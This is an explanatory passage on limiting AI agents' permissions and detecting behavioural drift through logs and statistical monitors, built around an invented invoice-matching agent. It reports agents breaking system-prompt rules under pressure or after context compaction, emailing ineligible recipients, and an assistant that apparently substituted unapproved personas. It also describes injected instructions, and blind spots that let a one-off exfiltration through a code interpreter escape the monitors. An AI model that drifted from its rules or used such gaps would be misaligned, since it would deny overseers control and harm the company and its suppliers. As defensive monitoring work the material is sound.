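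The study is limited because the researcher added some participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, and because nobody stood to lose real money or data. It also compared three complete designs, so it can't show why people with standing rules approved more. But even the most successful group let through 40% of the excessive actions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that, in real use, users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

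The company can settle most questions about what the invoice agent may do before any clerk sees them. It knows that matching invoices never requires emailing the ledger to an outsider, so it can forbid this outright. It can save approval requests for unusual cases and show the clerk exactly what extra access the agent is requesting.

### Fitting the plan to the grant, and the credentials to the policy

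Zhou and Zhang set out two conditions that these methods should satisfy together. The first concerns the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g to a required quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions already granted. The agent should choose

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G.

An agent should look for an adequate plan that fits within its existing permissions before asking for more. When the invoice agent receives a blurred scan, it could find an earlier copy in the invoice bucket or send the scan to an outside service. If it proposes the outside service, MiniScope will calculate the smallest set of scopes for that plan, but it won't detect that finding the earlier copy needs no new access. The ToolPrivBench results suggest that agents can't yet reliably make this choice by themselves.

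The second condition concerns what happens after someone approves a policy P. Let M(P) be the credentials and checks that put the policy into practice, and E(M(P)) everything they let the agent do. The function α describes those effects in the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The condition is

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

The credentials and checks must allow only what the policy allows. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the content and the recipient, but the system issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service finds the credential valid and delivers the summary. Each component applies its own rules correctly, but the credential does not include the policy's limit on the recipient.

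Narrowing a role to the task is easy to get wrong because common credentials can't express such specific limits. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues note in *PAuth* that OAuth typically grants a type of operation, such as making transfers, when the task calls only for a transfer of $100 to Bob. A token that lets the invoice agent update the ledger is also too broad if the clerk asked the agent to match a single invoice. The company has to enforce the missing limit in the ledger service or in a check on each call, like Progent's.

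A system can satisfy the second condition and still block actions that the policy allows. Blocking too many of them prevents useful work, as Noyan's classifier did for 21 of the 100 test tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

A series of individually valid calls can also exceed what the user approved. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege throughout an agent's life. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits one purchase and an agent that delegates it to two others, each allowed to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. An agent that retries after a timeout can cause the same problem, because the first purchase may have gone through. If the company ever lets an agent pay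 suppliers, it will need a shared record of what the agents have already paid or reserved, which checks on individual credentials can't provide.

### Whether a withheld credential can be misused

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that doesn't exist in its context, however well it reasons or evades detection. This is the best argument for narrowing permissions before a run. A monitor has to recognise an attack to stop it, but an agent without payment permissions can't pay anyone even if it is unmonitored.

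The argument is sound only if the agent cannot reach the credential. Keeping the credential out of the model's context is not enough if the surrounding program still attaches it to the model's tool calls. The agent may also get the same permission through a code interpreter's role or a key in a forgotten file, as happened at PocketOS. The company has to block every route to an operation, so it again needs to calculate everything the agent can reach.

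Withholding credentials also depends on a trustworthy description of the task. Noyan acknowledges that an attacker may be able to alter the description and that the classifier will then grant too much. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that reduces this risk by setting a ceiling on the agent's permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any repository files or tool output, so an instruction hidden in a file can't raise it. But this doesn't help if the task description comes from an outsider. If the company uses a supplier's email as the invoice agent's task, the supplier can influence the agent's permissions. The company's own software should write the task, for example as "match invoice 1187", and pass the supplier's text to the agent only after fixing the permissions.

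Finally, the argument doesn't apply to permissions the agent needs. Even if the company limits the invoice agent to setting the match mark on one entry, the agent can still mark an entry that doesn't match the invoice. The ledger receives the same call from the same principal whether the match is right or wrong, so no permission can allow only correct matches.

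## Stating the intended function and recording behaviour against it

The company also has to judge what the invoice agent does with the permissions it keeps. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) argues that a policy engine with fixed rules cannot detect drift, because it checks each request without a record of earlier ones. A log provides that record, but the company can interpret it only if it has stated the agent's function. If the number of invoices the agent reports as unmatched doubles, the agent may have a fault, or it may be responding correctly to a supplier who has begun sending bad order numbers.

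### From a purpose statement to expectations

The purpose statement for the invoice agent might read:

> The agent matches each supplier invoice to the ledger entry for the same purchase and marks that entry as matched. It changes nothing else in the ledger. If no single entry has the same order number and amount, it returns the invoice to the accounts team as unmatched. The head of accounts payable owns the agent.

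Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, point out that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are hard to test because they are partial and depend on context. The statement avoids this problem by specifying exactly when the agent must return an invoice. The company can then turn each part of the statement into an expectation that ordinary code can check. The details of the invoice example are invented.

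| Aspect | Expectation | A departure from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read an invoice, run code on it, search the ledger, update an entry | The code opens a network connection |
| Resources | The invoice named in the task and that supplier's ledger entries | A search for another supplier |
| Order of steps | Read, then search, then update | An update with no search before it |
| Volume | One to five searches and at most one update per run | Forty searches |
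| Recipients | The accounts team only | A message to a supplier |
| Time | Office hours, or the nightly batch at 03:00 | A run late on Sunday evening |
| Result | The marked entry has the invoice's order number and amount | A mark on an entry for a different amount |

The company can check all of these at the end of each run. Other expectations can be checked only across many runs. For example, if the agent normally returns about 8% of invoices as unmatched and the share falls to 1%, it may be forcing matches.

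The agent also needs to be told its purpose. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager whose agent emails quarterly reports to clients. Only 14 of its 415 contacts met the three conditions for receiving one. A manager sent the agent six messages pressing it to reach more people, none of which named an ineligible group or lifted a condition. When the system prompt stated the conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, it did so in 13 of 15, and one run reached 220 people. The abstract's lower figure of two in 15 comes from runs with three messages. The agent could hardly have followed conditions it was never given, but Voroshilov says small firms often deploy agents without stating them.

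In all 30 of those runs, the agent searched for ineligible contacts, whether or not it then emailed them. A log of sent emails would have missed the runs in which it searched for these contacts but did not email them. The invoice agent's log should therefore include its searches as well as its updates.

The company also has to check that the running agent has the approved instructions. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with six specified AI personas. After a move to a new development environment, three of them had been replaced by personas that nobody had specified, which an AI assistant in the new environment had apparently written. Comparing a hash of the deployed instructions with a hash of the approved ones before each run would catch a substitution like this.

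### Causes of drift

Each cause of drift tends to leave a different pattern in the log.

| Cause | How it might show in the invoice agent's traces |
|---|---|
| A changed model | Several measures shift at once, for all suppliers |
| A changed prompt or tool | A shift begins with a deployment and affects the steps that use the changed part |
| Accumulated memory | The agent uses the same tools, but their arguments change, perhaps for only one clerk |
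| New kinds of input | The shift affects one supplier or one invoice format |
| Planted instructions | A few runs that read the same text depart abruptly from the usual steps |
| Loss of the goal in a long run | Early steps look normal and later ones do not |

These patterns are only a starting point for an investigation. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines an interviewing agent whose largest change in measured behaviour came seven weeks after its last production deployment. The deployment might have taken time to show its full effect, an unrecorded change might have reached production, or the people being interviewed might have changed. The changelog was not enough to tell which. Logging the model, prompt and tool versions and the type of input for each run would narrow down the possible causes.

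### Changed models, stored memories and lost rules

A provider can point an API name at a newer version of a model without telling the customer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was repeated through the same API name after two months. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even a fixed version number may not guarantee fixed behaviour. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with one dated version of GPT-4o as an evaluator. In May 2026, eight repetitions showed that the evaluator strongly affected another agent's preferences. In June, the same test showed an effect of exactly zero in all eight. The paper concludes that the provider must have updated the model silently. That is plausible, but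 this is a single case, and a result of exactly zero every time could also come from a fault in the test, for example if the format of the answers had changed and the program could no longer read them.

Stored memories can change the details of a tool call without changing which tool the agent uses. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models professional tasks along with irrelevant memories about the user's private life. In one scenario, a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent sets validation to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". On average, memories with such a bias pushed 38–83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. These are worst cases, because Dabas and colleagues selected and refined the scenarios to produce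 as much drift as possible. If the invoice agent stores a clerk's remark that she hates waiting, any effect would probably appear in the arguments of its tool calls.

An agent may lose a rule during a long run. The surrounding program periodically replaces older messages with a short summary, a step called compaction, so that the history still fits in the model's input. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models by giving them a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history available, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of cases.

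The rule's absence from the summary explains most of this. In 81 compacted histories, agents broke the rule in 40% of the cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. The summaries were deliberately very short, and longer ones preserved the rule more often. Compaction reduced compliance with company-specific rules far more than with general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told. "Change only the match mark" is a company-specific rule, so it should go in the system message, which compaction left intact in Chen's tests, and not in a user message or a stored memory.

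### Experiments on goal drift

Agents can also drift from a goal that is still in their prompt. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no direct order to switch. Since no share served both goals, the purchases showed which one the agent was following.

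Let φ_b be the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when there is no pressure, and φ_e the share under pressure. The drift score is

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

An agent that invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it gets a drift score of 0.2, the difference between the two shares. Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds over 30 simulated quarters. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other nearly eliminated the drift.

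Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the agent pursued profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then had to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought new shares of the wrong kind. A company should therefore also watch for things its agent has stopped doing, such as returning unmatched invoices.

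The length of the history did not seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift grew with the number of such messages, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their previous actions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) similarly reports that breakdowns in long runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, had no clear connection with the model's input filling up. If copying is the cause, an invoice agent that has marked sixty invoices as matched in one run may be more likely to mark the next one as matched when it isn't. Starting a new run for each invoice is an easy precaution.

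Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the trading tests. Most models recovered well in a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the task. If the invoice agent goes wrong, its operator should start the replacement with a clean history.

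*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that how far an agent drifts from a rule depends on the direction in which it is pushed. Three models each completed 12 coding tasks in a row under a rule in the system prompt, while comments in the code argued against the rule. GPT-5 mini drifted little when the rule put security before speed, but when the rule put speed before security, it was breaking the rule in all ten runs by the ninth task. Many people would prefer the more secure code, but the agent was not following its instructions. A company that checked only the first few tasks would have missed most of the change.

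In these experiments, mostly simulations, researchers deliberately pushed agents away from their goals. The results show that drift can happen and suggest what encourages it, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. Such measurements are scarce. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, only 14 dealt mainly with whether a system's behaviour stays valid over time.

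### Rath's simulated figures

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows that modelled how groups of agents might behave. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and the task success rate was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and were not measured in deployed agents.

Rath's definition of drift also varies. The index combines 12 measures, such as how often agents choose each tool, into a score from 0 to 1. The method section counts drift when the score stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions, but the reported onset at 73 interactions uses a threshold of 0.85. The lower threshold would presumably give a later onset. Marín and Chaudhary list the 73-interaction figure under "observed data", although they acknowledge that Rath simulated the workflows. The individual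 measures may still be useful, but a company should not plan its reviews around the 73rd interaction.

### What each log record needs

Microsoft lists the fields an investigator needs: the agent's identity, its role, its effective scope, the resource, the action, the user it acted for, the time, and a correlation identifier that links the agent's step to the call in the downstream system. It warns that a log of only the model's responses looks like an audit trail but is useless for an investigation. A response such as "I have matched the invoice" doesn't show which entry the agent changed.

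To detect drift, the company should also record the arguments and result of each call, the type of task, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. An invented record might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:02:14Z",
  "run": "run-5512",
  "step": 3,
  "task_type": "electronic-invoice",
  "agent": "spiffe://example.com/invoice-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "clerk-204",
  "role": "invoice-matcher",
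  "effective_scope": "ledger.read ledger.update",
  "versions": { "model": "m-2026-08", "prompt": "14", "tools": "6" },
  "action": "update_entry",
  "resource": "ledger/entry/88213",
  "arguments": { "field": "amount", "value": "1840.00" },
  "result": "ok",
  "correlation_id": "c-7f3a91"
}
```

The role and scope allow this call, but the purpose statement doesn't, because the agent changed the amount. If the record left out the call's arguments, it would look the same as the record of a correct match.

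This record comes from an application trace, which the agent's own program writes. The cloud services and the operating system also keep logs, and each kind of record has gaps.

| Log | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application trace | The task, the order of tool calls, their arguments and results | What a command or script does after it starts, and any request that bypasses the tools |
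| Cloud or service log | Requests that reached the service, and the principal that made them | The task behind a request, and sometimes reads of individual files unless the customer has turned that logging on |
| Operating-system log | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | The task, the user, and usually the contents of encrypted requests |

Suppose the invoice agent sends a short script to its code interpreter, and the script uploads an invoice to an outside server. The application trace contains one ordinary call to the interpreter, with the script as its argument, and the ledger's log has no record of the upload. Only a log from the machine running the interpreter would show the connection, but not which invoice the agent was working on.

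The correlation identifier joins these records. The agent's program creates one for each call and sends it with the request, and the ledger writes it to its own log. The company can then look for calls that appear in only the trace or only the ledger's log. A ledger update with no matching step in the trace means something used the agent's credential without going through its tools. If the trace reports a step as successful but the ledger has no matching update, the trace is wrong. If the ledger can't store the identifier, the company has to match records by principal and time, which becomes unreliable when twenty copies of the agent run at once.

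The agent's role should not allow it to edit or delete these logs. The logs will contain suppliers' details, so the company also has to restrict who can read them.

### Building a baseline from trusted runs

A purpose statement can specify that the agent should search before it updates, but the number of searches it usually needs probably has to come from a baseline of its measured behaviour. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of measurements for each agent, including how often it chooses each tool, completes a task or hands one to a person. It also recommends updating the baseline regularly, which accounts for legitimate changes but can also make slow drift part of the baseline.

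The company should keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent and each type of task. Suppose a clean electronic invoice needs one search and a blurred scan needs four. In a combined baseline, four searches for an electronic invoice would look normal. A new model, prompt or tool counts as a new version, because it can change how the agent usually behaves, even if the new behaviour is just as good.

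Before a new version goes live, the company can run it on a stored set of invoices. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as "match" or "return as unmatched". If the versions differ on 14 of 200 stored invoices, D is 7%. The change may be an improvement, so someone has to read those 14. D does not count cases where both versions choose "match" but mark different entries, so finding those requires a separate check of the result.

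Some of the 14 differences may be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. The company should run the old version twice on the stored invoices and compare D with the disagreement between those two runs.

The number of runs a baseline needs depends on how rare a behaviour it has to include. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least once something that happens in a share p of normal runs, the company needs n runs such that

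(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p.

A baseline needs about 300 independent runs to have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. Rath's simulation used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its baseline. Even if runs are independent, 20 of them have a 36% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run out of 20, and a detector would later treat the missed behaviour as abnormal. Estimating a rate also takes many runs. If the agent returns 24 of 300 invoices as unmatched, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

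AWS's period of two to four weeks is therefore enough for some types of task and far too short for others. At 50 electronic invoices a day, the company collects 300 in six days. If it receives two handwritten invoices a week, collecting 300 of those will take almost three years. For rare types, it is better to rely on the written expectations and have a person check each run.

A run should count as trusted only if someone has checked its result or code has compared the marked entry with the invoice. Being early or free of errors is not enough. In Voroshilov's simulation, the agent applied all three conditions correctly in the runs where nobody put pressure on it, yet about 10% of the people it emailed could not be shown to be eligible, because duplicate records gave conflicting information about them. The fault was in the data, so Voroshilov reasonably excludes it when measuring drift. But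 if those runs were used as the baseline, one doubtful recipient in ten would count as normal.

The invoice agent could have a similar fault from its first day. If it ignored small differences in amount, every early run would contain the same mistake, and later runs would match the baseline. The company should write its expectations before it looks at the log, apply them to the candidate runs, and have a clerk check a random sample against the original invoices. If the clerk checks 60 runs and finds no wrong matches, the true share of wrong matches is probably below 5%. In a month with 1,000 invoices, that could still mean up to 50 wrong matches that would look normal against the baseline.

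## Detecting change across many runs

With a trusted baseline, the company can look for changes that no single run would reveal. It may be normal for the invoice agent to export a file in one run, but probably not in every second run. The usual method is to calculate each tool's or resource's share of the agent's recent calls, such as the last 100, and compare it with the share in the baseline. The company raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

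### Measuring the distance from the baseline

Suppose the invoice agent can also export files. It occasionally does this to send the accounts team a list of unmatched invoices, but it has recently started exporting more.

| Kind of call | Baseline share (q) | New share (p) | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.091 |
| Look up a supplier | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Write to the ledger | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.010 |
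| Export a file | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new shares from the baseline:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

To calculate the divergence, the company divides each kind of call's current share by its baseline share, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the new calls. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and positive otherwise. Here it is about 0.149 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The shares of reads and exports changed by similar numbers of percentage points, but exports became ten times as common, so they account for most of the divergence.

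The result depends on the direction of the comparison. The divergence of the baseline from the new shares is only 0.077. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends measuring the divergence of the new shares from the baseline because this responds strongly to new behaviour. The reverse is better at detecting behaviour that has disappeared, such as when an agent no longer returns unmatched invoices, so it may be worth calculating both.

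If a tool's baseline share is zero, a single use makes the divergence infinite. Ba suggests using the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares both sets of shares with their average and is always finite. Marín and Chaudhary add a small amount to every count in the baseline. For the invoice agent, any use of a tool that never appeared in 300 trusted runs probably deserves its own alarm, which needs no statistics.

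### How much of the distance could be chance

A divergence of 0.149 means little until the company knows how many calls it comes from. Ba shows that if the baseline is exact, the agent hasn't changed and the calls are independent, then

2m × D(p‖q)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of calls in the window and r the number of kinds of call. With four kinds, chance alone pushes this figure above 7.8 in 5% of windows.

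In a window of 20 calls, the new shares mean ten reads, five lookups, three writes and two exports. The test figure is about 6.0, which an unchanged agent would reach or exceed about 11% of the time, so there is no alarm. In a window of 100 calls with the same shares, the figure is 29.9, far above the threshold of 7.8. If the shares held constant as the window grew, the figure would pass the threshold at 27 calls.

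Smaller changes take much longer windows to detect. If exports had risen to only 3% of calls and reads had fallen to 58%, the figure would not reach 7.8 until about 294 calls, so the absence of an alarm in a short window is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

After an alarm, the company can use the last column of the table to find the cause. Ba suggests ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative and listing any kind of call that contributes at least twice an even share of the total, which is half when there are four kinds. Exports contribute about 69%, so the investigation should start there.

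Many monitoring systems use a fixed threshold regardless of window size. A common measure, the population stability index, adds the divergences in the two directions, which gives 0.226 for the invoice agent. By convention, a value below 0.10 indicates little change, a value of 0.25 or more indicates significant change, and anything in between is moderate. The invoice agent's change would therefore count as moderate whether the value came from 20 calls or 2,000.

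Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this index on census data over 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed. With a threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days. Ba's theory explains much of this. For a measure divided into ten groups, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 with 50 records, and Singh's data had 14 measures. Another detector in the test almost never raised a false alarm but also hardly ever detected a real change, so a low number of false alarms is not enough to recommend a detector.

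Repeating even a well-calibrated test produces false alarms. If the company runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate on a fresh window each day, it should expect one or two false alarms in a 30-day month, and has a 79% chance of at least one. Testing several measures at once produces more. Marín and Chaudhary monitor both tool calls and transaction outcomes, and raise an alarm if either changes. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1% or below, they allow each test only 0.5%. But a stricter threshold makes real changes harder to detect. The share of alarms that are real depends on both the threshold and how common faults are.

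### Rare calls and calls that come in groups

The chi-squared threshold is an approximation, and rare calls make it unreliable. Ba gives the usual rule that the baseline should predict at least five calls of each kind in the window. Exports make up 1% of calls, so the window needs at least 500 calls, and the results for the 20-call and 100-call windows are rough. In the 20-call window, the overall test raised no alarm, although an unchanged agent would make two or more exports only 1.7% of the time. A company that had decided beforehand to watch exports would have had a reason to investigate.

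Marín and Chaudhary avoid the approximation by using simulation. They draw 5,000 artificial windows of 200 tool calls each from the baseline shares, calculate the divergence of each window, and set the threshold at the value that only 0.5% of the windows exceed. They have not yet tested their system on running agents.

Their artificial windows are still built as if each call were independent, but an agent's calls are not. A blurred scan may lead to six reads in a row, and a timed-out export may lead to several retries. If the agent's program made every call twice, a window of 100 calls would contain only 50 separate decisions, and the test figure would be twice as large as it should be. In the four-category example, a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal windows would then flag about 27%.

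The company can preserve these groups by resampling whole runs:

1. Choose trusted runs from the same version of the agent, with the same mix of task types as the live window.
2. Draw runs at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until they fill a window of the usual size.
3. Calculate the divergence of this artificial window from the baseline.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and use the value that only 5% of the windows exceed as the threshold.

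An artificial window may then contain a run with six reads, as a real window might, and the threshold rises to allow for it. But resampling cannot reproduce anything missing from the trusted runs, and it loses patterns that span several runs, such as the rush of invoices at the end of each month. The company could keep some of these patterns by drawing whole days instead of runs, but it would need many more days of trusted records.

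### When the reference has the wrong sample size

The baseline is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. This matters little if the baseline is much larger than the live window, but if they are the same size, treating the baseline as exact roughly doubles the test statistic. Ba calculates that with five kinds of call, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 32%.

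In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) found an even more severe version of this error. Their method monitors an agent's written reasoning rather than its tool calls. A program converts the reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure drift as the difference in direction between the average vector from recent runs and a baseline, the average vector from validated runs.

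For the highest-risk agents, the baseline used 500 validated runs and the live window used 100. Setting the threshold by splitting the baseline runs into two halves and measuring how far apart their averages usually are makes it too low, because the average of 250 runs varies much less than the average of 100. A threshold set this way, with an intended false-positive rate of 5%, flagged unchanged agents about 90% of the time.

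The squared random error in the live comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, which is only 1.5 times the 1/250 + 1/250 for the two halves. This increase still puts almost every normal window over the threshold, probably because the vectors had 128 dimensions. Random differences added up over so many dimensions give nearly the same total each time. The invoice test has only four categories, so its results vary much more from window to window, and the same increase would raise its false-positive rate from 5% to about 16%.

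Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected the threshold by matching both sample sizes. In each of 1,000 rounds, their program drew 500 validated runs as an artificial baseline and another 100 as an artificial live window, then measured the distance between them. They set the threshold at the distance that only 5% of rounds exceeded. The invoice company can do the same by redrawing both the baseline and the window in each round.

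With the corrected thresholds, all ten unchanged agents in the simulation stayed within bounds, and the monitor flagged all seven agents with added drift. This is a weak test of how well the monitor would work in practice, because the vectors were artificial and the added drift was large enough to put those agents at 3.3 to 8.3 times their thresholds. The finding that the split-half method fails is more convincing, because it follows from the sample sizes.

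The monitor also has two levels of response. If the drift is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times it, a person reviews a sample of the agent's recent reasoning while the agent keeps running. If the drift is larger than that, or the review isn't resolved within a time limit, the system quarantines the agent and blocks any agents that depend on it. The limit is two days for the highest-risk agents and 14 for the lowest. This is sensible because a 5% threshold will flag some normal windows by design, and reviewing them is much less disruptive than shutting down the agent each time.

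But the multiplier of 1.5 does not carry over to other measures. In the 128-dimensional simulation, chance would almost never produce a value 1.5 times the threshold. In the invoice test, 1.5 times the threshold is 11.7, which an unchanged agent would exceed in about one window in 120. With a new window each day, the company would quarantine an unchanged agent about three times a year. It should set the quarantine level from resampled runs too, with a much lower false-positive rate than the review level.

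### Running totals for slow changes

Testing each window separately ignores the results of earlier windows. Suppose exports rise from one per 100 calls to three. Three exports in a single window are unremarkable unless almost every other window has three as well. Cumulative-sum detection adds up these small excesses. The method dates to Page's work in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites that work in proposing that companies monitor language models for a change that begins at an unknown time.

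Let xₜ be the number of exports in window t. The company keeps a running total,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit h. The allowance k is usually about halfway between the normal rate and the rate the company wants to detect, so two exports per window is a reasonable choice here. A normal window brings the total down, though never below zero, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later rise.

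Suppose the agent makes 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 3 exports in eight consecutive windows. The total stays at zero for the first four, then rises to 1, 2, 4 and 5. If h is 5, the alarm comes in the eighth window, though no window had more than four exports.

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. These averages are for windows of 100 independent calls, with exports rising from the normal 1% of calls to 3% after the change.

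| Rule for raising an alarm | Windows between false alarms | Windows needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more exports in one window | 291 | 5.5 |
| Running total reaches 3 | 159 | 3.4 |
| Running total reaches 5 | About 2,100 | 5.4 |

With a limit of 5, the running total detects the rise about as quickly as the single-window rule, with one-seventh as many false alarms. Lowering the limit to 3 detects the rise two windows sooner but produces 13 times as many false alarms. The company might accept the extra false alarms for an export that could disclose suppliers' bank details, but probably not for a small rise in repeated reads.

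Real agents will not match these averages exactly, because calls come in groups and behaviour may keep changing after it first departs from the baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* suggests a formulation that allows for both. The company can compute the running total on resampled trusted runs and choose a limit that gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

The running total has to use a fixed baseline, because one that the company keeps updating can absorb slow drift. When a new version of the agent gets its own baseline, the company should also reset the total and recalculate the limit, since the old false-alarm rate no longer applies.

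### Early warning in a simulated bank

Monitoring the share of decisions that goes to each kind of action can sometimes give a warning before the harmful action becomes common. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, tested this in a simulation at Santander AI Lab. Their agents chose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited, and made 400 decisions at each step. A violation occurred when prohibited actions exceeded 10% of decisions.

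One monitor counted only prohibited actions. The other used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the shares of all eight kinds of action with their expected values. The researchers set both thresholds so that each monitor raised a false alarm in at most 5% of the episodes without drift. The monitor that compared shares warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the one that counted prohibited actions.

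The researchers stress that they designed the drift to show early signs. For the first 70 steps, the agents only shifted between permitted actions, which the prohibited-action monitor could not detect. Prohibited actions increased only after step 70. The 65-step warning depends heavily on how long the researchers made the first phase. An agent that went straight to the prohibited action would have given no such warning.

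The simulated agents also followed fixed rules rather than using language models. Both monitors eventually distinguished every drifting episode from the normal ones, so they differed only in timing. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues have not yet compared their monitor with simpler methods such as cumulative sums. The result is a good reason to count permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, but it can't be used to estimate how much warning a real company would get.

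For the invoice agent, an early sign might be a rise in supplier lookups before any increase in exports. The rise could also have a harmless cause, such as a batch of invoices with missing order numbers. Earlier warnings usually come with less evidence about what the change means.

### What counts miss

Counting tool calls doesn't show what the agent did with each tool. If the invoice agent starts changing ledger amounts, those changes count as ledger writes, just as match marks do. The divergence is zero as long as the shares of the four kinds of call stay the same.

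A detector can reduce this problem by examining each call's arguments. *DriftGuard* (2026) scores a change of tool separately from a change in the tool's arguments, such as a different field, scope or destination. Rath's drift index also calculates a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the values given to each tool. The invoice company could separate ledger writes that mark a match from all other ledger writes, though a rule based on the purpose statement would already catch the first write to any other field.

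Counting every possible argument separately is impractical. If the company divided the four kinds of call by ten groups of suppliers, it would have 40 categories, and a window of 100 calls would average 2.5 per category. The company would then need far more calls to detect the same change. Tracking a few important distinctions is more useful, such as whether the agent looked up the supplier named on the invoice or a different one.

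Shares also don't show changes in volume. If the agent starts making twice as many calls of every kind for each invoice, all the shares stay the same. The company needs a separate running total for the number of calls per run.

Counts of calls also omit how the calls relate to each other. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which may be an attempt to keep each payment below a reporting limit. Five transfers of the same size to five different suppliers would produce the same count. The counts are also the same whether an update comes before or after a search.

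The most serious gap is that counting calls can miss a harmful act the agent commits only once. Suppose the baseline is one export per 100 calls. If the agent uses that one export to send every supplier's bank details to an outsider, the count still matches the baseline.

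## Detecting a single run that leaves its function

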